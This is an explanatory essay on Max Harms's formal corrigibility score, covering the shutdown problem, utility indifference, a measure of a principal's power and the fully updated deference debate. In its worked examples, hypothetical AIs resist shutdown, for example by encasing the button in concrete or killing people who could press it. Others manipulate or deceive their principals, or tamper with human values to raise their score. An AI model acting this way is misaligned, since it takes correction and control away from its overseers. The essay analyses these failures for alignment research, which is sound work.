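# Max Harms's formal corrigibility score: averaging a principal's gains over sampled values

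## Corrigibility, the shutdown problem and why a formula was wanted

Corrigibility is an AI's disposition to help the people it works for correct it, change it or shut it down, without resisting or manipulating them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies how to keep advanced AI under control, introduced it as a new problem area in a 2014 announcement, *New paper*. A decade later Max Harms, a researcher at the institute, reopened the problem with a research agenda set out in a series of essays (*0. CAST*, Harms 2024). One of them, "Formal (Faux) Corrigibility", gives a formula for scoring how corrigible an AI's behaviour is. The score rises with how much the human in charge gains from having their own actions steer the world, averaged over the many things that human might want. Harms listed flaws in the formula from the start, and in November 2025 he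 published a worse flaw, that an AI maximising the score would ruin the world.

### Principals, policies and expected utility

Harms uses "principal" to mean the person or group whom an AI should serve and who may correct it. Economists use the same word for anyone who has another party act on their behalf. Harms distinguishes the principal from ordinary users. For a very powerful system, he imagines something like five people whom governments choose for their wisdom and stability, and whose consensus counts as the principal's wish.

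A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every situation the AI might meet. In chess, a policy assigns a move to every position. A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for outcomes the agent prefers. An agent rarely knows which outcome an action will bring, so the standard theory ranks actions by expected utility, the sum of each possible outcome's utility multiplied by its probability. A bet on a fair coin with a utility of 10 for heads and 0 for tails has an expected utility of 5. An expected-utility maximiser always takes the action with the highest expected utility. It need not calculate expected utility internally, since a simple rule of thumb can produce the same choices. When a system does compute an explicit number and uses it to choose actions, Harms calls that number a score.

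Expected-utility maximisers are hard to correct. Suppose an AI maximises a function U and then learns that its programmers meant to give it a different one, U*. Switching to U* would lead to outcomes that rate poorly by U, so the AI has a reason to stop the switch, by deceiving the programmers if that would work. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) argue in *Corrigibility* that this holds for almost any goal, even when the AI is intelligent enough to know that its goal is a mistake. They say that a corrigible AI must at least tolerate, and preferably help with, attempts to alter it or turn it off; not manipulate or deceive its programmers; tend to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them; and preserve the programmers' ability to correct it as it modifies itself or builds new systems.

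Harms thinks a single idea lies behind lists like this one. By his definition, a corrigible agent "robustly acts to empower the principal to freely fix flaws" in its structure, thoughts and actions, including the consequences of those actions, without creating problems the principal did not foresee. "Robustly" means that the behaviour survives damage. For example, a robust factory for spacecraft parts, when disrupted, either makes good parts more slowly or halts and raises the alarm, but never ships defective ones. "Freely" rules out an AI that leaves the principal nominally in charge while secretly controlling the principal's decisions.

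Corrigibility in this sense differs from good conduct. Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, give the example of a principal who tells an AI to throw away all the food in the pantry. The AI notices that some of the cans are still good and donates them to a food bank. Potham and Harms class this as a failure of corrigibility because the AI was pursuing something other than the principal's power to correct it, and produced a result the principal did not expect.

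### The shutdown problem

Soares and his co-authors wanted a case small enough for mathematics, and chose a button. The model has three steps. The AI acts. The programmers then press a shutdown button or leave it alone. The AI sees which, and acts again. The programmers have a first attempt at a utility function for the AI's ordinary work, possibly a flawed one, and a second utility function that rewards shutting down. The task is to combine the two so that the resulting AI

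1. shuts down if someone presses the button,
2. has no incentive to prevent the press,
3. has no incentive to cause the press,
4. builds successors and subsystems only if they obey the button too, and
5. otherwise gets on with its work.

The first requirement is easy to meet. Harms shows this with an AI whose task is making paperclips, a stock example of an arbitrary goal, and which maximises the following score.

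| What happens | Score |
|---|---|
| Nobody presses the button | The number of paperclips in the solar system |
| Somebody destroys the button | −100 |
| Somebody presses it and the AI keeps running | −100 |
| Somebody presses it and the AI shuts down | +100 |

This AI is still dangerous, even though it will keep the button intact and shut down when somebody presses it. Suppose it could make a million paperclips, and there is an even chance that the humans press the button. If the AI leaves things alone, it expects half of 1,000,000 plus half of 100, which is 500,050. If it uses effort that could have made a thousand paperclips to encase the button in concrete so that nobody can press it, it gets 999,000. Killing everyone who could reach the button would work equally well. The penalty for destroying the button doesn't apply, because the button is still intact under the concrete.

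Harms then makes paperclips hard to get by replacing the first row with 100 times the fraction of the solar system's volume that consists of paperclips, which will stay close to zero. Leaving things alone is now worth about 50, half of the 100 for a shutdown. An AI that presses its own button, or frightens the humans into pressing it, gets the full 100.

Soares and colleagues prove the general version. Write *c* for the reward for shutting down when told, *v* for the value of carrying on undisturbed, and *χ* for the cost of tampering, measured in lost work. Let *p* be the chance that nobody presses the button if the AI does not tamper, and *δ* the amount by which tampering raises that chance. Tampering pays whenever

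δ × (v − χ − c) > p × χ.

However small *δ* is, a low enough *c* makes the left side larger, and the AI prevents the press. Similarly, a high enough *c* makes the AI bring the press about, if necessary by deliberately doing harm so that its programmers want to stop it. In the simplest version of the model, the designer can remove both motives by setting *c* equal to the most the AI could get by carrying on. But that balance has to hold at every moment. An AI that starts out balanced and then wins the lottery would lose more from a shutdown than before.

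Harms tries two further variants, and neither helps much. If a spoken command to stop replaces the physical button, the AI has a motive to silence anyone who might give the command, or to scare them into giving it. If shutdown instead depends on what a hypothetical onlooker would have commanded, the AI has a motive to manipulate the onlooker. Harms concludes that making an AI respect the shutdown command is the easy part, and that the problem is the AI trying to control whether the command comes. He wants an AI that tries to keep the principal in control.

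### Utility indifference

The 2015 paper examines utility indifference in more detail than any other remedy, and credits it to Stuart Armstrong, one of its four authors. The designer adds a correction to the shutdown reward, equal to what the AI expects to earn if nobody presses the button minus what it expects from the shutdown reward alone. The AI then expects the same total whether or not the button is pressed. It will not give up any reward to change the odds of a press, and it shuts down when the button is pressed.

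Soares and his co-authors found two failures themselves and left the shutdown problem open. The AI will not give up any utility to make its successors or its machinery obey the button, because the correction compensates it for the loss. It also acts as if nobody will ever press the button, so it can gain by having the button pressed whenever the news is bad. In their example, a coin flip is worth 10 to the AI on heads and 0 on tails, so watching the flip is worth 5. If the AI first builds a small arm that presses the button on tails, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the AI values this plan at 10.

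Harms's larger objection is that indifference, even if it worked, would not produce the AI he wants. An indifferent AI has no reason to repair a broken button, to bring the principal relevant facts, or to ask before doing something strange. It may still release a bioweapon that kills everyone, because humans can interfere with making paperclips in ways other than pressing a button. He thinks trying to secure shutdown separately is a mistake, and compares it to growing an animal's organs one at a time and stitching them together. In his view, an AI that its principal can reliably shut down has to be corrigible in every respect. He supports this claim with examples but does not prove it.

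### CAST, and what the formula was for

Harms proposes Corrigibility as Singular Target (CAST), which means training an AI to have corrigibility as its only basic goal. Everything else it does would follow from what its principal asks for. If the principal wants paperclips, the AI makes them because doing so is part of being corrigible. He gives two main reasons for preferring this to training an AI on human values. First, corrigibility is a much simpler concept, so training has a better chance of getting near it. Second, it is almost the only useful goal that doesn't lead an AI to resist changes to its goals, so an AI that has only roughly learnt it might help its makers correct the remaining errors. Adding another basic goal would spoil this second advantage by giving the AI something to protect. Harms says his work does not represent MIRI's position, and he thinks it would be most prudent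 for the world to stop building more capable AI until the science catches up.

The formula had a modest place in this plan. Harms called it a "trailhead to future work", and he had said beforehand that a simple concept people can point to matters more than an exact measure of it. He thought explicit metrics tend to blind people to better ideas nearby, but he wanted mathematics to help him catch his own mistakes. Someone who thinks about corrigibility only in words can overlook a difficulty by picturing a helpful human servant who would do the sensible thing, whereas a formula applied to a toy problem gives an answer that its author did not choose.

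Harms did not want anyone to train a powerful AI on his formula. He called that a grave mistake, because the measure was wrong and incomplete and nobody could compute it at scale. Rather than train on an approximation, he argued, it would be better to have the AI imitate carefully chosen examples of corrigible behaviour, where human intuition can spot a subtle failure. A year later his position had softened somewhat. In a June 2025 paper, Potham and Harms list reinforcement learning (training by reward) on a formal corrigibility metric as one of five methods to test, and cite the 2024 formula for the metric. Agents would learn with simulated principals, and their successful runs would become training data for language models. What the agents had learnt to value would also feed into the reward for later training, which comes close to what Harms had advised against. Five months after the paper,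 he published a fatal flaw in the formula.

### A score made by hand

Before the formula, Harms wrote a cruder score for the shutdown problem. It assumes that the principal has already told the AI to make paperclips.

| Condition | Points |
|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 |
| The principal is there and can give commands that express what they prefer | +50 |
| The AI did as the principal commanded, shutting down included | +100 |
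| The AI acted to manipulate the principal, which covers disabling or killing them | −200 |

Paperclips do not appear in the table. The AI makes them because the principal told it to, and it stops when the principal tells it to stop. Under Harms's numbers, an AI that leaves the principal free and obeys gets 150, whether the command was to carry on or to shut down. An AI that leaves the principal free but ignores the commands gets 50. If the AI talks the principal out of pressing the button and then obeys, it gets 50 + 100 − 200, or −50. Manipulation always results in a negative score because the penalty is larger than both rewards together.

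This AI generally prefers to stay on, since it can protect the principal and follow commands more easily while running. The solution depends entirely on the fact that it prefers being shut down to manipulating anyone, so it could still resist shutdown in ways it doesn't count as manipulation. Soares and colleagues had warned that an AI with a motive to mislead people and a penalty for deception has a reason to look for ways of misleading them that the penalty doesn't cover. Harms's score weakens that motive, because the AI has no separate goal, such as making paperclips, to defend. The score doesn't remove the motive, since an AI that earns 100 points for following commands still does better with a principal who gives easy ones.

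Everything therefore depended on the meaning of "manipulate", which Harms found hard to define even without language. He imagines a robot sharing a grid of tiles with a human who plants flags. The human may want to plant a flag on any tile, so a rule against violence will not keep the robot out of the way. It has to guess where the human is going. A robot that never moved might avoid manipulating anyone, but a robot with work to do must move.

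An AI can interfere with a person more through speech than through physical obstacles. A lie can stop someone from doing what they want, much as an obstacle can, and so can true statements that lead them to a false conclusion or distract them from what they were trying to think about. Speech can also change what a person wants. In Harms's view, steering someone into a choice is manipulation even if the choice is better for them.

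Another problem with the flat penalty was that nearly anything an AI does has some tiny chance of shifting the principal's values. Under a strict reading, almost every action would lose 200 points, and any threshold for ignoring small shifts would be as arbitrary as the 200. Harms needed a quantity that varies by degree. He started from the idea that manipulating people, as he had been using the word, amounts to disempowering them, because it blocks their ability to change the world to suit their values. To measure disempowerment, he first needed a way to measure a person's power.

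## Power: whether the world responds to the principal's actions

Harms starts from the everyday idea that a person has power over some part of the world if their wants shape it through their actions. Someone who never thinks about the colour of their kitchen still has power over it if they could repaint the walls whenever they chose. So a measure of power has to cover things the person might have wanted as well as things they do want. It also has to distinguish getting what they want by acting from getting it some other way.

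### The causal graph

Harms represents the situation of an example person, Alice, as a Bayes net, a diagram in which each node stands for a feature of the world and each arrow for a direct influence. The probabilities at a node depend on the nodes that point to it. Alice's values depend on things like her genes and whether somebody has brainwashed her. Her values influence both her deliberate actions and signals she doesn't choose to give, such as body language. Her actions also depend on her beliefs, and they affect many parts of the world, including her diet and whether Bob likes her.

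Harms reduces this to four nodes connected by six arrows. The nodes are the environment, Alice's values, her actions, and the domain. The domain is the part of the world being studied, such as her diet. The environment is everything upstream of her values, including whatever an AI has set up around her. Harms averages over everything else.

| Arrow | Example |
|---|---|
| Environment → Values | Somebody brainwashes Alice into loving pizza |
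| Environment → Actions | Somebody pressures her to order pizza |
| Environment → Domain | The kitchen runs out of cake |
| Values → Actions | She orders what she likes |
| Values → Domain | Servants read her face and bring what she likes |
| Actions → Domain | Servants bring what she orders |

Harms also makes two simplifying assumptions. The environment can make some values far more likely than others, but every possible set of values keeps at least a tiny probability. Whatever Alice's values are, every possible action, including doing nothing, also keeps at least a tiny probability. The measure needs both assumptions because it depends on what would happen in odd combinations, such as a person who hates pizza ordering pizza. If that combination had zero probability, the graph would not specify what would happen.

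### Local power

Take one environment, *x*, and one set of values, *v*. Here *v* is a utility function over outcomes in the domain. Harms defines her local power as

localPower(x, v) = E[v(d)] − E[v(d′)]

where the two outcomes, *d* and *d′*, come about differently:

- for *d*: v′ ~ Q, a ~ P(A | x, v), d ~ P(D | x, v′, a)
- for *d′*: v′ ~ Q, a′ ~ P(A | x, v′), d′ ~ P(D | x, v′, a′)

E means the expected value, and "~" means "sampled from". P(A | x, v) gives the probability of each action by someone with values *v* in environment *x*, and P(D | x, v′, a) gives the probability of each outcome in the domain. P stands for beliefs about how the world works, either ours or the AI's. Q is a fixed distribution over possible values, with simpler values more likely.

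The second set of values, *v′*, is easier to follow if we imagine a person who holds them. This person, the stand-in, is in Alice's position and has values drawn at random from Q.

| | First term | Baseline term |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the action | Alice | The stand-in |
| Whose values can affect the domain directly | The stand-in's | The stand-in's |
| Who judges the outcome | Alice | Alice |

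Only the top row differs between the columns. Local power is therefore how much better the outcome is, by Alice's values, when the action comes from her values rather than someone else's. Harms subtracted a baseline so that a score of zero would mean powerless, but he later found the fatal flaw in that subtraction.

In the middle row, the first term doesn't let Alice's own values affect the domain, although in real life they do. Harms chose this because an earlier version failed. That version compared the result of Alice's action with the result of her doing nothing. He imagined an AI that watches her body language and, as soon as she does anything at all, rearranges the universe to suit her values. Alice might be pleased, but the earlier version would assign her a great deal of power even though her choice of action had no effect.

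Sampling the stand-in's values removes that credit. The AI now reads the stand-in's body language while Alice acts, so its responses to body language suit the stand-in and benefit Alice only by luck. Harms describes the test as whether the world would still look good if Alice's action had been a mistake, something a person with other values would not normally do. If it would, the world is responding to the action.

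Harms gives a reason to fix the environment as well, imagining an AI that uses a random number to choose both its own goal and what the human will value. If the number is a coin toss, the AI might make Alice love pizza and serve pizza on heads, and make her love cake and serve cake on tails. Anyone who knows only that Alice loves pizza can infer that the coin landed heads, and will conclude that she gets what she wants. Fixing the environment also fixes the toss. If it is heads, pizza arrives whatever Alice wants or orders, so her local power is zero.

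### Queen Alice's dinner

In Harms's worked example, Alice is a queen with many servants and the domain is her diet. The only foods are pizza, cake and broccoli, which she rates at 80, 10 and −50 on a scale from −100 to 100. She orders her favourite 90% of the time and each of the others 5% of the time. In this example, Q gives each food a whole number on the same scale, with every number equally likely.

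In the first case, the servants are a bit incompetent and bring what she ordered 70% of the time and each of the other two foods 15% of the time. They pay no attention to her face, so the stand-in's values don't affect the first term. Each cell below gives the chance of one combination and what it adds to the expected value.

| | Pizza arrives (80) | Cake arrives (10) | Broccoli arrives (−50) | Total |
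|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orders pizza (90%) | 63%: 50.4 | 13.5%: 1.35 | 13.5%: −6.75 | 45 |
| Orders cake (5%) | 0.75%: 0.6 | 3.5%: 0.35 | 0.75%: −0.375 | 0.575 |
| Orders broccoli (5%) | 0.75%: 0.6 | 0.75%: 0.075 | 3.5%: −1.75 | −1.075 |

The rows add up to 44.5.

In the baseline, the stand-in orders. Under Q, each food is equally likely to be the stand-in's favourite, so each is equally likely to be ordered and to be served. Alice values a random dish at (80 + 10 − 50) / 3, or about 13.3, on average. Her local power is 44.5 − 13.3, or about 31. Harms also expresses this as roughly 15% of the distance between the worst and best possible values.

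If the servants always bring what Alice ordered, the first term becomes 0.9 × 80 + 0.05 × 10 − 0.05 × 50 = 70. The baseline is still 13.3, so local power rises to 56.7, as it should when the servants are better. (Harms writes "about 56".)

Local power can also be negative. Suppose the servants always bring one of the two foods Alice did not order, chosen at random. Harms doesn't work through this case, but the first term would be −15 and local power about −28. The negative score means that Alice would do better if somebody with random tastes placed her orders.

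Finally, Harms imagines servants who read Alice's body language and always bring her favourite food, whatever she orders. In the first term, they read the stand-in's body language and bring the stand-in's favourite, which could be any of the three foods. They do the same in the baseline, so both terms equal 13.3 and local power is 0. Harms describes this as Alice going "from powerful to totally powerless".

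Harms needed the stand-in because the earlier version, which compared acting with doing nothing, could score servants who ignore Alice's orders above servants who obey them. If the servants bring a random dish when Alice does nothing, those who read her face would score 80 − 13.3 = 66.7 under that version, and the perfectly obedient ones would score 56.7. Changing only the baseline would not have fixed this. If the stand-in ordered in the baseline but the servants still read Alice's own face in the first term, they would again score 66.7.

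Local power also depends on how much Alice cares what she eats. If she rated the foods at 8, 1 and −5, perfect servants would give her a local power of 5.7, a tenth of the earlier figure, although they obey her just as well. Harms could have avoided this by rescaling every set of values so that the best food scores 100 and the worst −100. He chose not to, because that would assume diet is all Alice cares about, and he wanted to allow for people who don't mind much what they eat. He did keep fixed limits on the values, because without them comparisons between sets of values would favour whichever set used the biggest numbers.

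Harms then averages local power over all the values that Q might produce, and calls the result power. It depends on how Alice would act, and how the world would respond, under each possible set of tastes, not on the tastes she actually has. In the dinner example, power is about 43 with perfect servants and about 23 with servants who are right 70% of the time (Harms does not give these figures).

### Making Alice order pizza

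In the comments on the essay, Simon Skade (Towards_Keeperhood) objected that an AI seeking a high score might leave Alice's values alone and manipulate her actions. Some orders are easier to fill than others, so the AI might, for instance, get her to order pizza every time.

Harms replied with a calculation. Suppose pizza is the easiest thing to provide, and the AI arranges the environment so that the human asks for pizza regardless of their values. The order is then pizza in both the first term and the baseline, because the stand-in in the baseline is in the same environment. The two terms were otherwise already the same, so they are equal and power is zero. With perfect servants and Alice's real tastes, for example, each term is 80. Harms wrote that power comes from the causal link between values and actions, and that a principal whose actions stop depending on their values has lost that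 power.

Suppose the AI interferes only half the time, so that Alice orders pizza no matter what she wants on half the evenings and orders as usual on the others. With perfect servants, the first term is halfway between 80 and 70, which is 75. The baseline is halfway between 80 and 13.3, which is 46.7. Local power is 28.3, exactly half of what it was, because the forced evenings add the same amount to both terms and cancel. This holds for any food the AI pushes, and for any pressure that affects everyone the same way whatever they want, so an AI scored on power would lower its score by applying such pressure.

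Harms suspected more generally that any pressure on the principal's action that comes from the AI and not from the principal's values is disempowering, and he thought this could be proved. As stated, the claim looks too strong. Suppose the kitchen has run out of cake, and the servants bring broccoli to anyone who orders cake. One person rates cake at 80, pizza at 10 and broccoli at −50, and always orders their favourite. They order cake and get broccoli. Now the AI falsely announces that the cake has gone mouldy. Everyone whose favourite is cake orders their second choice, and this person gets pizza. The lie raises their local power from −20 to 30 and power averaged over Q from about 25 to about 33, so the AI's score goes up.

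A true announcement that the cake had run out would have raised the score by the same amount. So Harms's reply answers Skade's example, in which Alice orders pizza no matter what she wants, but it doesn't resolve the whole worry. The formula still rewards the AI for steering people, honestly or not, from orders it can't fill to orders it can, if the result suits them better. This incentive is limited to wants the AI can't satisfy, because an AI that could bake a cake would score higher, at about 50, by baking one.

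### Whether zero is the right verdict

In several of these cases, Alice gets exactly what she wants but has no power. The figures below use her original tastes. The middle column shows what she would get in real life, where the servants see her own face.

| Arrangement | Average value of dinner to Alice | Local power |
|---|---|---|
| Servants always follow her orders | 70 | 57 |
| Servants read her face and ignore her orders | 80 | 0 |
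| An AI makes her order pizza | 80 | 0 |
| A random dish every night | 13 | 0 |
| Broccoli every night | −50 | 0 |

Harms thinks a score of zero matches the intuition that a person whose actions change nothing has no power, even if their goals are being met. The score would be a bad measure of how well off Alice is, since it gives the same result for her favourite meal and her least favourite.

The best argument for Harms's view is that servants who act on a person's facial expressions serve well only until they misread one. If they become convinced that Alice loves broccoli, she will eat it every night, whatever she orders. Harms makes the same point about a far more capable machine when he discusses AIs that do what their principal wants. Suppose an AI could read a person's innermost desires with nanomachines and arrange the world to match. If it were confident that it knew better than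 the person, it would not stop when told to shut down, because shutting down is a poor way to give the person what they want. That machine would score highly on a measure of satisfaction. It gets no credit under local power, as you would want from a measure meant to help with correction.

Satisfaction is also a flawed target because, as Harms notes, an AI that aims only to help its principal get what they want might manipulate them into wanting something easy to provide.

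The same reasoning applies to milder cases. Alice makes the wrong order 10% of the time. Suppose the servants quietly correct her slips by looking at her face, so that if she orders broccoli but looks like she wants pizza, she gets pizza. Servants who do this consistently bring her favourite whatever she orders, which is the second row of the table, so her local power falls from 57 to 0. If they instead asked her "did you mean broccoli?" and she then always ordered correctly, it would rise to 67. On this measure a servant should ask, because asking strengthens the link between her values and her orders, whereas guessing bypasses her orders. Harms similarly concludes that one way to empower someone is to give them a means of putting their values into words and encourage them to use it.

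The verdict is weaker because it depends so much on what counts as an action. Harms puts deliberate behaviour in the actions node and leaves out reflexive body language. If facial expressions counted as actions, the servants who read Alice's face would be following her actions perfectly, and her local power would be 67 instead of 0. The formula does not determine which is correct. In another of Harms's examples, Alice writes on her blog that eating ice cream cheers her up. One day when she is sad, she sends her AI agent to buy groceries that do not include ice cream. A sale leaves the agent with money to spare, and it believes she would want ice cream if she were there. Harms offered this as a case where training for corrigibility and training for full alignment with her values might call for different behaviour. If the blog post is only evidence about her values, buying the ice cream adds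 nothing to her power. But she wrote the post deliberately, so it is also an action. Harms raises the same difficulty about a diary, and asks where to draw the line between what a person wants and what they say.

Harms does have a reason for drawing a line somewhere. He thinks it would be very bad if an AI treated a person's unreflective thoughts as instructions, because people need room to consider what is best before they direct it. He could not control an AI well if it responded to the words running through his head. That supports counting only what a person does on purpose, which would put the blog post in the same category as an order. It may be better to say that the post is an action but not a request for ice cream today.

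The essay *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* makes a more basic criticism, that ordinary ideas of power and manipulation rest on an intuition that free will has no causes. If Bob lies to someone about what a button does and they press it, people attribute the press to Bob's will rather than the victim's. But the essay argues that every choice has causes, and so do a person's deepest desires. The better an AI can predict someone, the less sense it makes to describe them as exercising power.

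Harms's measure avoids part of this criticism. If servants know days ahead that Alice will order pizza, she loses no local power as long as they would have brought cake had she ordered cake. Prediction alone doesn't reduce her power, because the measure compares what happens with what would have happened if she had ordered according to different values. The rest of the criticism still applies. Harms's graph has an arrow from the environment to Alice's values, but his measure of power samples those values from Q and doesn't use the arrow. An AI could therefore talk Alice into loving pizza without changing her measured power, as long as her servants were obedient.

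## Which values are sampled, and why not the real ones

The stand-in's values are drawn from Q rather than from P, which contains the AI's beliefs about what Alice really values. Harms considered using P but rejected it because it would reward the AI for tampering with Alice's values. Using Q can still seem odd, because it measures Alice's power by imagining her with tastes picked almost blindly, even when the AI has good reason to think she loves pizza.

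### How real values would reward tampering

Harms starts his argument with the extreme case in which the AI is certain of Alice's values, so P puts all its probability on a single value function *v*. A stand-in whose values come from P then always shares Alice's values and gives the same orders. The two terms of the formula are therefore equal, and local power is 0 however obedient the servants are. Harms compares this to fatalism. If Alice could only ever have had one set of values, we stop seeing her values as the cause of her choices.

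Alice's power would therefore depend on how predictable she is, and an AI can change how predictable somebody is. Harms gives no numbers for this, but we can calculate some from the dinner example. Suppose Alice could have only two sets of tastes. In one she rates pizza at 80, cake at 10 and broccoli at −50, and in the other the ratings for pizza and broccoli are swapped. She still orders her favourite 90% of the time. If both the judge's and the stand-in's values in the formula are drawn from P, local power is 0 when they match. When they differ, it is 110.5 with servants who always obey, and about −55 with contrary servants, who never bring what she ordered.

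| AI's confidence that Alice prefers pizza | Chance that the two sets differ | Power with obedient servants | Power with contrary servants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 99% | 2% | 2.2 | −1.1 |
| 90% | 18% | 19.9 | −9.9 |
| 50% | 50% | 55.3 | −27.6 |

With obedient servants, an AI that is 99% sure about Alice can raise her power from 2.2 to 55.3 by scrambling her tastes until she is equally likely to want pizza or broccoli, without improving the servants. With contrary servants, it can raise her power from −27.6 to 0 by making her tastes completely predictable, again without changing the servants. Harms expected power to be positive in most situations, so the AI would usually have an incentive to make people's values more random. He called an AI that does this "a really bad idea".

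Q removes both incentives because its author writes it down in advance. Nothing the AI does to Alice changes Q, so changing how predictable she is doesn't in itself raise the AI's score. Any distribution fixed beforehand would work. Harms favours simple values for other reasons and admits the choice is somewhat arbitrary. Q doesn't penalise changing people's values, though, so Harms uses a separate factor for that.

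### Power as an average over Q

With Q settled, Harms can write power in an environment *x* as a formula:

power(x) = E[localPower(x, v)], with v ~ Q

Since the stand-in's values *v′* also come from Q, the full calculation involves two independent samples.

P still supplies the probabilities of actions and outcomes, but the AI's opinion about which values Alice has makes no difference to her power.

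Using sampled values instead of the principal's real ones can make a large difference. With perfect servants, power in the dinner example was about 43. If the kitchen stops stocking broccoli and serves pizza to anyone who orders it, power falls to about 21, because a third of the people Q might produce like broccoli best. But the real Alice hates broccoli and only ever orders it by mistake, so her average dinner improves from 70 to 76.5. An AI that maximised this score would keep the broccoli, even though an AI that cared about her satisfaction would remove it.

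### Fully updated deference

A reader asked Harms how his idea related to designs in which the AI is uncertain about human preferences. Harms answered that even an AI that knows what its principal wants deep down should not pursue it unless the principal directs it to. He said the difference between P and Q expresses this rule formally.

The designs the reader had in mind come from Stuart Russell and his group at the University of California, Berkeley, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). Their AI aims to satisfy human preferences without being told what they are. If somebody reaches for the off switch, the AI accepts shutdown because it treats the attempt as evidence that the person knows it was about to do something people would dislike.

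Researchers at MIRI objected that an AI's uncertainty about its goal gives it only a temporary reason to listen to people, and called the problem fully updated deference. Imagine an AI that thinks the right goal is to make either paperclips or staples, and that humans know which. It could let people switch it off and pursue the right goal themselves. But because it is more capable than they are, it could achieve more by staying on, watching people until it worked out the answer, and then pursuing the goal itself. After that, it would have nothing more to learn from people, and so no reason to listen to them. An AI that foresees this has a reason to avoid shutdown even while it is still unsure. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), a lay account of the dispute, describes an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour but isn't sure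 what that colour is. Such an AI has a reason to ask people which colour they prefer, but not whether they want paperclips.

The obvious remedy, making the AI believe that it can't learn the right goal by watching people, would undo the original reason for deferring. The AI would then treat a person's attempt to switch it off as no evidence about the right goal.

Some people who favour Russell's approach accept the conclusion, because they think an AI that has correctly worked out what people want no longer needs correcting. But an AI that has worked it out incorrectly may be just as sure. If it is convinced that you love vanilla ice cream and you ask for chocolate, it can decide that you are embarrassed by your plain tastes and bring vanilla.

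An AI that maximises power over Q keeps its reason to listen to Alice. However much it learns about her, the score still averages over the same spread of values, so it has to rely on her actions to tell which of them to serve. A narrower version of the ice cream problem remains, because the AI uses P to judge what each kind of person would say. If it believes that vanilla lovers usually ask for chocolate, it will take a request for chocolate as a request for vanilla. Q can't protect Alice from an AI that misunderstands her words in this way, but that is probably an easier problem than an AI that is too sure of her tastes, since people use words in public and an AI has many examples to learn from.

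### Doing what the principal wants

Seth Herd, who writes about AI alignment and favours training AIs to follow instructions, doubted that the distinction between wants and actions was so important. In the comments on Harms's essay, he proposed defining a corrigible agent as one that wants whatever its principal currently wants. If the principal doesn't want anybody to manipulate their future values, the agent doesn't want that either. Commands would be especially strong, but not conclusive, evidence of what the principal wants.

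Harms replied with an example about himself. On Monday, he would like to be more inclined to exercise on Tuesday. But he is wary of modifying himself and doesn't trust an AI to rearrange his neurons. An agent that served his wants might make the change anyway, because he wants the result. Harms thinks a corrigible agent should ignore that preference and follow his instructions, even if his mistrust is unjustified.

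Herd answered that he would both want and not want this change, and that a good agent would notice the confusion and ask. Harms disagreed that the agent would necessarily ask, because an AI that can predict how a confused person would resolve the conflict has no need to. He said Herd's system was vulnerable to fully updated deference, and that if its model of somebody's preferences had a flaw, it could plausibly act against what that person said.

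Herd partly conceded the point. He still thought it fine for an AI to do what he wanted instead of what he said, but only if it had exactly the right definition of "what I want", and giving it that definition would bring back the whole problem of teaching it values. For example, it might decide that he would rather live in a simulation as the celebrated hero of the world than see the real world go well. He therefore preferred that the AI follow instructions, so that it would guess as little as possible, though he acknowledged that this puts a heavy burden on the people giving the instructions. He still suspected that Harms's corrigibility amounted to doing what the principal wants, with an emphasis on instructions and an awareness of possible error.

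In ordinary use the two agents might be hard to tell apart, since an unsure agent of Herd's kind would check with its principal much as Harms's would. They differ when the AI is confident. If an AI rearranges Max's neurons to fit a wish he never acted on, the change doesn't depend on anything he did, so it adds nothing to his power. Harms applies the same reasoning in *0. CAST*, where he disagrees with Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, and argues that corrigibility won't emerge by itself from training an AI to satisfy people's immediate preferences.

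### What Q contains

Harms says more about why Q should be fixed than about what should go into it. The dinner example can weight all possible sets of ratings equally because there are only 201 × 201 × 201, or about 8 million, of them. Equal weights don't work for an infinite list of possible value functions, because the probabilities would add up to either infinity or zero instead of 1. Some functions have to get more weight than others, and Harms gives more to the simple ones.

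Harms writes that the probability should be inversely proportional to complexity. Taken literally, this fails too. If complexity is the length in binary digits of the shortest description, the number of possible descriptions doubles with each extra digit, while a weight of one over the length falls much more slowly, so the total is still infinite. The usual fix in information theory is to halve the weight for each extra digit and use a code in which no description is the beginning of another, so that the total can't exceed 1.

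The weights now depend on the language used to write the descriptions. For any two general-purpose languages, the lengths of the shortest descriptions of the same thing differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be large, and a difference of only ten binary digits changes a weight by a factor of 1,024. Harms's essay doesn't specify which language to use. The choice matters whenever the AI can't prepare for everything. If the kitchen has room for only two foods, the AI could leave out cake because the language has a long name for it and a short one for broccoli.

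Harms bounds all values but doesn't rescale them, so functions that use the whole scale count for more. Suppose half the people Q might produce rate the foods at 100, 0 and −100, and the other half at 10, 0 and −10. With perfect servants, the first half have a power of 85 and the second half 8.5, so the first half account for ten-elevenths of the total. A person who cares only about dinner will tend to use the whole scale, and their values are often simpler to describe than those of somebody who cares about dinner, family and the weather. The common scale and simplicity weighting therefore both tend to favour single-minded values.

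Many of the values in Q will be ones no human holds. Harms accepts this because the spread stops the AI from relying on its own picture of the principal. The drawback is that the AI spends effort keeping the world ready for wishes nobody will have. The formula also needs a probability for every action that a person with such values might take. There is plenty of evidence about how pizza lovers order dinner but none about how a human who valued only the number of staples would talk to an AI, so the AI would have to imagine those probabilities.

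### A learned prior

In November 2025, Skade suggested replacing Q with a prior (a starting distribution) that the AI could learn over the fairly short-term goals humans tend to have. He read "values" in the formula as goals of this kind that a principal might want fulfilled. He was responding to a version of the formula from which Harms had removed the baseline term. Harms worried that under this version, the AI would fall back on whatever values Q happened to favour when the principal's action left their wishes unclear. Skade thought that would probably be fine if the distribution described real human goals.

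His proposal would get rid of the staple enthusiasts and, with them, most of the dependence on a description language. Whether it brings back the old incentives depends on when the learning stops. A prior trained on records of past requests and then frozen is as safe from tampering as Q. If the prior keeps learning from people whom the AI can influence, the AI again gains by changing them. Under the original formula, it would gain by making their goals more varied. Without the baseline term, it would gain by making them easy to please, since a population that rated every food at 100 would give it the highest possible score whatever it served.

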